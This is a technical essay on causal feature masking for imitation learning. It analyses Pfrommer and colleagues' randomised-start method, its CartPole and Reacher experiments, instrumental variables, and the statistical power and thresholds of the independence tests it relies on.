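Proposition 3 describes a case in which randomising the state lets the algorithm correctly mask one more feature. The seed affects both a nuisance feature and a state variable, nothing else affects the nuisance feature, and the state variable affects the action. With natural starts, the shared seed makes the nuisance feature and the state variable dependent, so the algorithm keeps the nuisance feature. Randomising the state removes this dependence, so the algorithm masks the nuisance feature. For example, when a recording starts mid-drive,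 earlier events have determined both whether the brake light is on and whether a pedestrian is present.

The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes that the investigator draws the state variables independently of one another, although the method as described allows any distribution with a nonzero density. If she used full tanks mostly for the drives that started with a pedestrian, fuel level and braking would be dependent. The algorithm would then keep the fuel gauge, which it would have masked if the two had been unrelated in natural recordings.

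### CartPole and Reacher

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks. The expert in each was an optimal controller, a program that computes the actions with the lowest total penalty. They added a display of the previous action to the images as a nuisance feature.

In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The four state variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The nuisance was a square in the top-left corner of the image whose colour ranged from green to red depending on the last force. The square covered about 5% of the image, which was probably large enough to keep the β-VAE from dropping it, as it tends to do with small details.

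In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip towards a black dot. The nuisance was a red dot in the corner that moved horizontally with the last torque at one joint and vertically with the last torque at the other.

| | CartPole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps per trajectory | 100 | 200 |
| State variables | 4 | 6 |
| Latents | 3 | 12 |
| β | 100 | 1,000 |

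For CartPole, Pfrommer and colleagues used a reaction horizon of 3 and a threshold of 0.001. Two of the latents each mixed the cart's position with the pole's angle, and the third encoded the colour of the square. The mixing was not a problem, because the expert needs both position and angle. The third latent's D was below the threshold for all four state variables, so the algorithm masked it.

Pfrommer and colleagues compared the masked policy with plain behaviour cloning and with a policy trained on images in which a hand-placed white square hid the nuisance, averaging each result over five runs. In both tasks, the masked policy did substantially better than plain cloning and came close to the policy trained with the white square, though a gap remained on Reacher. They attribute the gap to imperfect disentanglement. This is plausible, since a latent that carries both the joystick and part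 of the arm hurts the policy whether the algorithm keeps it or masks it. Giving the policy the simulator's own variables instead of the latents would test this explanation.

These experiments provide little evidence about the value of randomising the start. The first step has no previous action to display, so Pfrommer and colleagues drew one at random. In CartPole they drew it uniformly between −25 and 25, the full range of the force. The random draw made the nuisance independent of the state by construction, and would have done so with natural starts too.

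The expert's behaviour also played no part in masking the square. The square's latent failed the test against the state at the first step, before the expert's first action could affect the image, so an uncontrolled cart would have given the same result. The experiments do show that a β-VAE can isolate such a nuisance and that removing it helps the cloned policy. A harder test would start each demonstration in the middle of a run, with the square showing the force actually applied beforehand, and compare the masks from natural and randomised states.

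On a real car, even randomising the starting state may leave the nuisance linked to that state. The driver's foot is usually on the brake when the car starts at rest, but not when it starts at 50 km/h. The lamp then depends on the starting speed, which also affects what the driver does next, so the rule keeps the lamp. The investigator would have to hold the car still another way, for example with the handbrake.

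### Nuisance features that the rule keeps

Applying the rule by hand reveals several errors that Pfrommer and colleagues do not work through. The simplest occurs when the expert ignores a display of a real state variable. Suppose a driver judges speed from the passing road and never looks at the speedometer. The car's speed affects both the needle and the braking, so the rule keeps the speedometer. More data will not help, because both dependences are real. Speed affects braking only through the driver's view of the road, but the rule cannot distinguish this from an effect through the speedometer.

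If the expert reacts to every state variable, the second half of the rule always holds, and the algorithm masks only features that do not reflect the starting state at all. This was probably the case in CartPole, where balancing the pole at the centre of the track requires all four variables.

Keeping the speedometer may do little damage, since a policy that relies on it will drive well as long as it works. A brake light that comes on immediately is more dangerous if the camera frames lag behind the brake readings. The brake light in the first frame then already shows the first action, so it depends on the pedestrian, and the rule keeps the feature that produces the copier. Being conservative only protects the policy from losing an input it needs.

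### Used features that the rule masks

The rule can also mask a feature the expert relies on, if faithfulness fails. An example is the driver from the discussion of cancelling effects, who responds only to how far the car in front has moved between two frames. The investigator draws that car's starting position p and relative speed v independently. The first frame shows the car at p and the second shows it at p + v, so the driver responds to v.

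| State variable | Is the view in the first frame dependent on it? | Is the action dependent on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Position p | yes | no |
| Relative speed v | no | yes |

Neither variable passes both tests, so the rule masks the view of the car in front, the only thing the driver was watching. Holding the second position fixed would reveal the effect of the first, but the rule's tests hold nothing fixed.

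Adding the change between the first two frames as a feature would not repair the rule. That change depends on v, so the rule would keep it. But the second frame also shows the first action, so the change in the brake light would depend on the pedestrian, and the rule would keep the brake light as well.

Drawing the starting state uniformly can cause a cancellation of its own. Suppose an expert controls an arm with two joints and reacts only to the direction in which the forearm points, which is the sum of the two joint angles. If the investigator draws both angles uniformly from the full circle, the forearm is equally likely to point in any direction whatever the first angle is, and likewise for the second. The action is then independent of each angle taken alone, and the rule masks both. The proof of Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because its "almost every" applies to the seed and not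 to the starting distribution that the investigator chooses. A less even distribution would reveal the dependence, so it is worth trying more than one. (The Reacher expert also needs to know how far away the target is, so this exact case does not arise there.)

### Deterministic simulators

The fourth assumption excludes systems like the ones in the experiments. The CartPole simulator computes the next position exactly from the current state and the force, so once these are fixed, the next position has only one possible value and its distribution has no density. Similarly, if a controller always responds to a given state with the same force, the force has no density given the state. Theorem 1 therefore does not strictly apply to either task.

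Hoeffding's test requires only that the two tested variables have a joint density, which is a weaker condition than the assumption. In CartPole, the force at a given cart position varies with the other three state variables, so force and position can have a joint density even though the controller is deterministic.

The limits on the force also complicate the test. Whenever the best force would be above 25, the controller has to use exactly 25, so many episodes may share the same value. The pair then has no density, so the test may miss a dependence, though it will usually still detect a strong one. Pfrommer and colleagues leave the variants of D that avoid this problem to future work.

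### Why the starting state is not an instrument

Using a randomised quantity to learn about one that nobody randomised resembles the econometric method of instrumental variables. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) applies that method to imitation learning and gives three conditions for a variable Z to be a valid instrument for the effect of X on Y when a hidden confounder U affects both.

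- Z is independent of U.
- Z affects Y only through X.
- Z and X are dependent.

One of their examples is a pilot who flies a small drone in a steady wind. The wind is a confounder because it affects both the drone's position and the recorded actions. Let Z be the drone's offset from its course one step ago and U the wind, independent and each with variance 1. The offset now is X = Z + U. The pilot steers back by half the offset, and the wind adds U to the recorded heading, so the recorded heading is Y = −0.5X + U. Substituting for X gives Y = −0.5Z + 0.5U, which has zero covariance with X. A policy cloned from these recordings by linear regression would learn never to correct its course.

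For linear relations, the effect of X on Y is E[ZY] / E[ZX], where Z is the instrument. Here the ratio is −0.5 / 1 = −0.5, which matches the pilot's actual correction. Swamy and colleagues extend this method to nonlinear policies, using the past state as the instrument.

In Pfrommer and colleagues' method, the starting state meets the first condition because the investigator randomises it, and it meets the third whenever the feature reflects it. They acknowledge that it usually fails the second, because the state can affect the action along many paths that bypass the feature. In the speedometer example, suppose the needle shows the speed S plus some noise, and the driver's pedal position is A = −S. If S has mean zero and variance 1, the ratio is −1 / 1 = −1, which would mean that pushing the needle up by one makes the driver ease off the pedal by one, when the true effect is zero. Pfrommer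 and colleagues therefore treat a dependence on the starting state only as evidence of a possible cause and do not estimate the size of the effect.

If the driver could learn the speed only from the needle, as in a simulator with no moving scenery, the starting speed would be a valid instrument. The ratio would then measure how strongly the driver reacts to the needle.

The two methods also address different problems. An instrument is useful when something hidden affects both the inputs and the recorded actions. Spencer and colleagues pointed out in 2021, and Swamy and colleagues repeat, that de Haan and colleagues' experiments have no hidden confounder, because the learner sees everything that influenced the expert. The difficulty in those experiments is picking the right inputs from those the learner sees, which is also the problem Pfrommer and colleagues set out to solve.

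Past states are valid instruments only under further assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the history up to k steps ago as the instrument, which requires that the noise is added to the action and that noise terms at least k steps apart are independent. The longer the noise stays correlated, the older the history must be, and the less well it predicts the current state. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether a candidate instrument is valid when confounders affect actions over several steps.

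### Related work on starting conditions

An earlier method also changes the starting conditions, but it tests which inputs a policy needs, not which ones an expert used. *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning* (2021) first solves a robot task in a simulator from one starting state. It then changes a starting variable and runs the same solution again. If the robot now fails, the policy needs that variable as an input. For example, moving the block that the robot has to pick up would make the old solution fail, but repainting it would not. Unlike Pfrommer and colleagues' method, this one needs a simulator and a definition of success. However, it correctly treats a display that merely repeats the state as irrelevant. Changing only the speedometer's reading, for instance, would leave the old solution working.

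Recent papers mostly cite Pfrommer and colleagues as addressing a related but different problem. Shao and colleagues say that work of this kind implicitly assumes that the environment has no latent variables. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* states a weaker requirement, that the confounders be observable or embedded in the observations. Pfrommer and colleagues similarly say that, apart from their stated assumptions, their most significant limitation is the need for observable and cleanly separated nuisance features.

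Tagor and colleagues count the method among solutions that are heuristic or specific to one environment, and contrast it with their own approach, which gives a complete criterion for choosing the inputs. "Heuristic" is a little harsh for a method with a proof of what it keeps, even if the proof has a gap. They also leave out of the comparison that their own approach needs a causal diagram, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues require only control over the starting state and a record of what follows.

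## How sample size and thresholds change the verdict

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps every feature the expert uses as the number of episodes grows without limit. Their CartPole experiment used 1,000 episodes and a threshold of 0.001. With any finite number of episodes, whether a feature appears to be used depends on the strength of the dependence, the amount of data, and the threshold the investigator chooses.

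### Power and consistency

Power, the probability of detecting a dependence, rises with the strength of the dependence and with the number of samples. For a correlation ρ between two roughly normal variables, a test at the 5% level has 80% power with about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)])]² + 3

independent samples. The 1.96 is the cut-off of a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable falls below 80% of the time.

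| Correlation | Samples needed for 80% power | Power with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 780 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 3,100 | 35% |
| 0.02 | 19,600 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 78,500 | 6% |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of samples.

For normal variables the correlation test is consistent, meaning its power approaches one for any nonzero correlation as the sample grows. However, with 1,000 samples it detects a correlation of 0.01 barely more often than it gives a false positive. More samples would make 0.01 easier to detect, but at any sample size the test would still usually miss some weaker correlations. Consistency describes only the limit of large samples, so a test that doesn't use the data until it has a million samples can still be consistent.

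A test can control false positives and still be unlikely to detect dependence, even with 1,000 samples. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) describe a kernel test for cases in which the investigator already knows how to predict the feature and the action from the conditioning variables. For kernels that never exceed 1, the test rejects independence when its statistic is above 32√[ln(1/α)/(n − 1)], where n is the sample size and α is the permitted false-positive rate. They prove that the test keeps the false-positive rate at or below α at every sample size and, with suitable kernels, is consistent. But the true value of the quantity it estimates cannot exceed 1, while at α = 0.05 the threshold is 1.75 with 1,000 samples and falls below 1 only after about 3,070. He, Pogodin and colleagues call the test highly conservative and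 offer it to make a theoretical point.

### Episodes, not frames

These sample sizes assume independent samples, but the steps of one episode are not independent. In the toy brake-light model, 1,000 consecutive steps were equivalent to about 133 independent ones in a comparison of two unrelated cars. At that rate, 780 independent samples would take about 5,900 steps.

If a feature stays fixed throughout an episode, each episode provides only one independent sample of it. Suppose an investigator has 20 recordings of a robot, each 100 steps long with a single goal, and wants to know whether the robot uses its goal. Her data has 2,000 rows but only 20 samples of the goal. With 20 samples, the smallest correlation that the test detects with 80% power is about 0.59. Longer recordings would give her a better estimate of the robot's average behaviour for each goal, but they wouldn't increase the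 number of goals sampled.

The safe choice is to count each episode as one sample, as Pfrommer and colleagues do. If a fresh coin toss sets the feature at every step, the steps can count as separate samples, because each toss is independent of everything before it.

### A fixed threshold on Hoeffding's D

Pfrommer and colleagues compare the estimate D̂ with a fixed threshold γ rather than computing p-values. They explain that the threshold must be positive because real encoders separate features imperfectly, but they do not explain why they chose 0.001.

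The distribution of D̂ under independence shows what the threshold does. Even-Zohar gives Hoeffding's formula for it in large samples. On the scale where D has a maximum of 1, the formula is

N · D̂ → (30/π⁴) Σⱼ Σₖ (Zⱼₖ² − 1)/(j²k²)

where the Zⱼₖ are independent standard normal variables and j and k run over all positive whole numbers. The sum has mean zero and standard deviation √2/3, so D̂ scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.47/N. The figures below are calculations from this formula and not published results. Anyone who wants to rely on them should check them by simulation, which only requires drawing N pairs, computing D̂ and repeating this a few thousand times.

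With 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation is 0.00047, and an independent pair exceeds the 0.001 threshold about 4.3% of the time. The threshold happens to be close to the cut-off for a 5% test, which would be 0.00092. With a different number of episodes, independent pairs would exceed it at a different rate.

For two normal variables with a weak correlation ρ, D is approximately 5ρ²/(2π²), or 0.253ρ². It reaches the threshold of 0.001 at a correlation of about 0.063. If the correlation is weaker, D̂ settles below the threshold as the sample grows, and the algorithm eventually misses the dependence almost every time.

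| Episodes | Independent pair passes | Correlation 0.05 passes | Correlation 0.1 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 33% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 27% | 79% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 10% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | almost never | under 0.1% | almost always |

In the third column, collecting a hundred times more data turns a 27% chance of finding a real dependence into almost none.

A correlation can be weak because the feature has little effect or because it seldom comes into play. The first case could justify a fixed threshold, since a correlation of 0.06 explains only 0.4% of the variance. In the second case, the threshold may exclude a feature that matters. If an obstacle is present at 0.3% of starts and shifts the brake pressure by one standard deviation of its usual variation, the correlation between obstacle and pressure is only about 0.05, yet an engineer would not want to hide the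 obstacle from the policy.

Setting the threshold to zero causes the opposite problem. An independent pair then passes about 36% of the time, and more data doesn't help, because D̂ gets closer to zero as N grows but lands above zero just as often.

The two kinds of guarantee that Pfrommer and colleagues prove therefore place different requirements on γ. Theorem 1 guarantees that every used feature is kept only if γ eventually falls below every real dependence, so γ must shrink to zero. Masking the nuisance features that Theorem 2 and Proposition 3 cover requires γ to stay well above the noise, which shrinks like 1/N. A threshold that shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/N meets both requirements. For example, 0.0316/√N equals 0.001 at 1,000 episodes and 0.0001 at 100,000. At 100,000 it is still about 21 standard deviations above zero, but it lets through normal correlations down to about 0.02.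 The published algorithm holds γ fixed, so Theorem 1 does not cover features whose dependences are too weak to pass.

D is a sensible choice for detecting weak dependence. Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, compared it with Chatterjee's coefficient, a newer statistic that has attracted attention because it is simple and has a convenient normal distribution under independence. For the kinds of weak dependence they studied, the sample size needed by tests based on D is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, which is not true of tests based on Chatterjee's coefficient. For normal variables the constant is modest. A 5% test based on D needs roughly 1,000 samples to detect a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power, compared with 780 for the correlation test.

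### Combining 24 tests

The CartPole run used 24 tests, 12 between state variables and latents and 12 between state variables and actions. The algorithm keeps a latent only if some state variable passes a test of each kind, so its error rates differ from those of the individual tests.

Suppose the latent that encoded the coloured square is independent of the state. The expert probably responds to all four state variables, so the action half of the rule holds for each of them, and the algorithm keeps the square if any of the latent's four tests gives a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, this happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. At the 4.3% rate calculated above, the probability is 16%. The correct mask was therefore the likely result, but about one repetition in six would have left the square visible. With a threshold of zero, the square would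 have stayed visible 84% of the time.

Requiring two dependences protects against false alarms only when a state variable affects neither the feature nor the action. If the rule uses a single 5% test for each dependence and the two tests are independent, both give a false alarm 0.25% of the time.

Requiring the algorithm to detect both dependences also makes misses more common. Suppose a used feature reflects one state variable, and the algorithm has 80% power to detect each dependence. If the detections are independent, both succeed 64% of the time, and the algorithm masks the feature the other 36%. Independence is only an approximation because the tests use the same episodes, but the true probability that both succeed must lie between 60% and 80%. If the expert uses five such features and they pass or fail independently, the algorithm keeps all five only 11% of the time.

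Each test needs about 89% power to bring the chance that both succeed back up to 80%. For correlations of 0.1, that means about 1,030 episodes instead of 780. The algorithm is more likely to keep a feature that reflects several state variables, since any one of them is enough. With two independent routes that each succeed 64% of the time, it keeps the feature 87% of the time.

### When "not detected" means "hidden"

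In most research, a researcher who gets a non-significant result keeps the default assumption and perhaps collects more data. The masking algorithm instead hides the feature from the policy.

In the brake-light car example, a false positive may leave the light visible and a false negative may hide the pedestrian, and either error can produce a dangerous driver. The false negative, a missed dependence, is more harmful because no amount of training lets a policy brake for pedestrians that its images don't show. A policy that sees both the light and the pedestrian can still learn to brake for the pedestrian, and a later search can remove the light. Pfrommer and colleagues use the word "conservative" to promise that they avoid missed dependences.

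The usual settings of 5% significance and 80% power allow a miss rate four times the false-alarm rate. An investigator more concerned about misses could use a 20% significance level and aim for 95% power, which takes about 850 samples for a correlation of 0.1. With four tests per latent, however, an irrelevant latent would be wrongly kept 59% of the time, and reducing both kinds of error at once would require more data.

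### No conditional test is valid everywhere

Pfrommer and colleagues use only unconditional tests, for which shuffling the episodes gives valid p-values. Most tests on ordinary recordings need a conditioning set, which creates a more fundamental difficulty. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider a feature X, an action A and conditioning variables Z. They prove that if a test's false-positive rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and A are independent given Z, its power is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z, no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for every sample size, even if all the variables stay within known limits.

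He and colleagues give an example in which a test gets the wrong answer. Let Z be a normal variable, and let X and A each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus independent normal noise of variance 1. X and A are independent given Z, because Z determines the digit they share. But their correlation is about 0.89, and a test will wrongly reject independence given Z.

The same trick can imitate any dependence. Suppose X and A are dependent given Z, and a machine stores a billion recorded trials. For each draw, it picks a stored trial at random and writes the trial's number into the far decimals of Z, with a little separate noise to keep the distribution continuous. The exact value of Z then identifies the trial, which fixes both X and A apart from the noise, so X and A are conditionally independent given Z. But 1,000 draws from the machine look like 1,000 genuine trials unless it picks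 the same trial twice, which happens with probability about 1 in 2,000. So a test that rejects at most 5% of the time for every such machine can reject only slightly more often than that on the genuine process.

Dependence can be undetectable even when it is not slight. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. A test that must be valid for every conditionally independent distribution still has no power against these dependent distributions.

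Suppose one timer controls both the traffic light that a driver obeys and a signal on a side street that she ignores. An investigator tests whether the side-street signal affects her braking, conditioning on the time of day. Given the exact time, the signal provides no further information about her braking. But a regression that changes smoothly over the day averages across the red and green phases, so the signal will appear to influence her.

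### Thresholds for conditional tests

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters's theorem requires. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-positive rate falls to 5% or below as the sample grows, but the guarantee doesn't specify a sample size that works for all of them. Sutherland points out that the t-test for a zero mean also has only this weaker guarantee over all distributions with finite variance, yet it is consistent.

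Sutherland proves that no conditional-independence test can meet even the weaker guarantee and also be consistent. For any 5% test that meets this guarantee and any small margin, the test detects some dependent distribution with probability at most 5% plus that margin, however large the sample. The shrinking threshold that works for Hoeffding's D does not help here. If the threshold on a measure of conditional dependence shrinks to zero so that the test detects every dependence, the false-positive rate for some conditionally independent distribution will rise to 100% at some arbitrarily large sample sizes.

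A fixed threshold does better. Sutherland constructs a test whose power approaches one for every dependence above a chosen size. Below that size, the power falls linearly with the size of the dependence but stays above 5%. At half the chosen size, it approaches 52.5%. This gives an investigator who must use a conditional test on continuous data a reason to decide in advance how large a dependence must be to matter.

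The theorem doesn't apply when the analyst knows how X was randomised. The imitation machine works only if X depends on the hidden digits of Z. If the analyst sets the brake light by coin toss, she knows that it doesn't depend on those digits and can rule the machine out. This is why the conditional randomisation test can control false positives exactly and still detect dependences. Without randomisation, she has to make an assumption about the data, for example that the distribution of the feature and the action changes only gradually with Z.

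He and colleagues argue that conditional tests often fail in practice because of ordinary prediction errors, not hidden digits. If the regressions on Z miss part of its influence, that part remains in the prediction errors for both the feature and the action, and it shows up in the test as dependence.

Weighting some values of Z differently from others can make a test more powerful, but He and colleagues find that choosing the weights for power can also make false positives more common. For the policy that brakes when exactly one of two warning lights is on, the products of the prediction errors are +¼ when the second light is off and −¼ when it is on, so they cancel. Multiplying the products by −1 whenever the second light is on makes them all +¼, and the test can then detect the dependence.

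### Faithfulness does not provide a sample size

Faithfulness rules out dependences that cancel exactly, but near-cancellations can still mislead a test. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) examine this problem for recorded data by distinguishing two kinds of consistency. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution that fits the assumptions, the probability of a wrong conclusion goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size makes errors rare across all those distributions, counting only effects of at least a size chosen beforehand.

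Robins and colleagues' main example has a possible cause X, an outcome Y and an unobserved common cause Z, with a known time order. Under faithfulness, if X and Y are independent, X has no effect on Y. If they are dependent, the procedure is inconclusive, because Z could be responsible. They prove that such procedures can be pointwise consistent but never uniformly consistent.

One of their illustrations shows why. All three variables have variance 1, and

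X = 0.9Z + noise and Y = bX − 0.8Z + noise.

The correlation between X and Y is b − 0.72. At b = 0.72, the effect of X exactly cancels the influence of Z, which violates faithfulness. At b = 0.73, the distribution is faithful, but the correlation is only 0.01. An investigator with 1,000 samples would wrongly conclude that X has no effect about 94% of the time. She would need about 78,500 samples for 80% power, and about 785 million at b = 0.7201. For any sample size, there is some faithful distribution in which X has a large effect that the test would probably miss.

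Randomising X removes the problem because X no longer depends on Z. If the investigator drew X at random with the same variance, the correlation between X and Y at b = 0.73 would be about 0.51, and about 28 samples would be enough. Robins and colleagues note that uniformly consistent tests exist for randomised experiments. Such tests also exist if the investigator observes Z, provided Z has a fixed, finite number of values.

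Pfrommer and colleagues randomise the starting state but not the features, so an investigator can reliably test whether the state affects a feature and whether it affects the action. Concluding that the expert ignores the feature still depends on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel exactly. Even if the state's effects only nearly cancel, they could mislead the investigator at any given number of episodes.

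Stronger assumptions can restore uniform consistency. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) proposes two for structural equation models. The basic idea is to assume that real dependences are not close to zero, rather than only that they are not exactly zero. For example, an investigator who assumes that every real dependence has a correlation of at least 0.1 can use the power formula to calculate how many samples she needs. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) uses a related condition that limits how nearly effects can cancel among three mutually connected variables. These assumptions are not easy to verify from the recordings, because the dependences they forbid are the ones too weak to detect.

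### Features with known answers

An investigator can measure the error rates of her own procedure by adding control features whose answers she knows.

She could create an unused control by drawing a patch of random colour in the corner of each episode's images before encoding them. If the procedure flags the patch as used, that is a false positive. One control is little evidence about the false-positive rate, but if the procedure flags none of 59 independent controls, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. The controls should resemble the real features. A feature copied from a different episode keeps its natural pattern over time, so it might reveal errors caused by the similarity of neighbouring steps, which a patch whose colour changes at random in every frame would not.

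An investigator can measure the procedure's power with a used control, a feature that the actions are known to depend on. She adds a small multiple of a random feature to the recorded actions, enough to give a correlation of, say, 0.1, and reruns the whole procedure. If she does this 200 times and the procedure finds the feature in 160 of them, its power is about 80%, give or take 6 points. This works even when no formula gives the procedure's power, but the estimate applies only to the kind of effect she planted. A procedure that detects a feature added to the action may still miss one that matters only in combination with another.

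Controls are especially useful when the p-values rely on large-sample approximations. Simnacher and colleagues note that these approximations can produce too many false positives in small samples.

### Reporting what the test could have found

A report of "no dependence detected" means little unless it also gives the smallest dependence that the test had a good chance of detecting. A correlation test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28 with 100 samples, 0.09 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 10,000. Given this figure, readers can judge whether an effect the test could have missed would have mattered.

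Conditioning makes the smallest detectable effect larger. With 100 samples, holding 50 variables fixed raises the smallest detectable partial correlation from 0.28 to 0.39. The loss of sensitivity can be much worse with categorical variables, for which Averin and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the conditioning set. Flexible tests for continuous data, such as kernel and nearest-neighbour tests, also become noisier as the set grows.

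### Testing for the absence of an effect

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the effect is at least as large as some margin. The investigator hides the feature only if the data contradict that assumption. In practice, she checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose the policy is a network and a researcher sets the brake light by coin toss. The network brakes in 20.5% of 1,000 trials with the light on and 19.8% of 1,000 with it off. The difference is 0.7 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 3.7. If she decided beforehand that differences below 5 points don't matter, she can conclude that the light has no important effect on the overall braking rate. With 100 trials in each group and about the same percentages, the interval would run from about −9 to 10. An ordinary significance test would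 again find no significant difference, but an equivalence test could no longer rule out a difference of 5 points or more.

An equivalence test on a correlation with a margin of ±0.1 needs about 850 samples to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true correlation is zero. A margin of ±0.05 needs about 3,400. Detecting correlations of 0.1 and 0.05 takes similar numbers of samples, so showing that a feature is unimportant takes about as much data as finding one that matters.

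The masking algorithm could use this to give three verdicts. It would keep a feature if a test detects the required dependences, mask it if an equivalence test shows that, for every state variable, at least one of the two dependences is too small to matter, and otherwise report that more episodes are needed. Until those are collected, leaving the feature visible would be safer. The equivalence margin has to be set on a quantity that captures the kind of effect being tested. For example, a correlation near zero does not exclude a U-shaped dependence, and the overall braking rate can stay the same even when a feature has opposite effects in different scenes.

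Equivalence tests cannot reliably show that an effect is negligible when the recordings may have hidden causes. Robins and colleagues prove that in this setting, assuming faithfulness, no method gives valid confidence intervals for the causal effect that reliably exclude wrong values as the data grow.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to limit false alarms across many tests. It divides the significance level by the number of tests. For all 24 CartPole tests, it would lower the level from 5% to 0.21%, which would keep the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%. But with 780 samples, the power to detect a correlation of 0.1 would fall from 80% to 39%. A feature that needs two such detections would be kept only about 15% of the time, again assuming the detections are independent.

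This is a poor tradeoff when a missed dependence is the more harmful error. The investigator could correct only for the four tests that can keep a particular latent by mistake, which gives each test a level of 1.25% and a power of 62%. She could also apply the same reasoning to misses. If the expert uses five features and each needs two detections, there are ten possible misses. Giving each test 98% power keeps the probability of any miss below 20%. With tests at the usual 5% level and correlations of 0.1, this takes about 1,600 episodes.

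### Stopping early

Collecting episodes takes a lot of resources, so an investigator may want to check the results as they come in and stop once she has an answer. Repeating an ordinary 5% test on the growing data raises the false-positive rate to about 14% with five equally spaced checks and 19% with ten.

A sequential test lets the investigator check the results as often as she likes. One kind works like a series of bets, and is easiest to understand when a fair coin decides whether the light is on. The investigator starts with one unit of play money. After each trial, she looks at the scene and the action but not at the coin, and bets part of her money at even odds on whether the light was on. If the action does not depend on the light, she has no useful information about the coin and cannot expect to gain. The probability that her money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, however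 long she plays. She can therefore reject independence at the 5% level as soon as her money reaches 20 units.

If the policy brakes exactly when the light is on and the bettor stakes half her money each time, each win multiplies her money by 1.5, and she reaches 20 units after eight trials. If the action lets her guess the coin correctly only 60% of the time and she bets a fifth of her money each time, she needs about 150 trials on average to reach 20 units. A test at the 5% level with a fixed sample size and 80% power would need about 190 trials.

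In 2024, Grünwald and colleagues published a general sequential test of conditional independence for features whose distribution given the other variables is known. A sequential test of independence can only end by finding a dependence, so an investigator who hopes to mask a feature also needs a stopping rule for concluding that any dependence is negligible. She can use a confidence interval that remains valid under repeated checking, and stop when it lies inside her equivalence margin.
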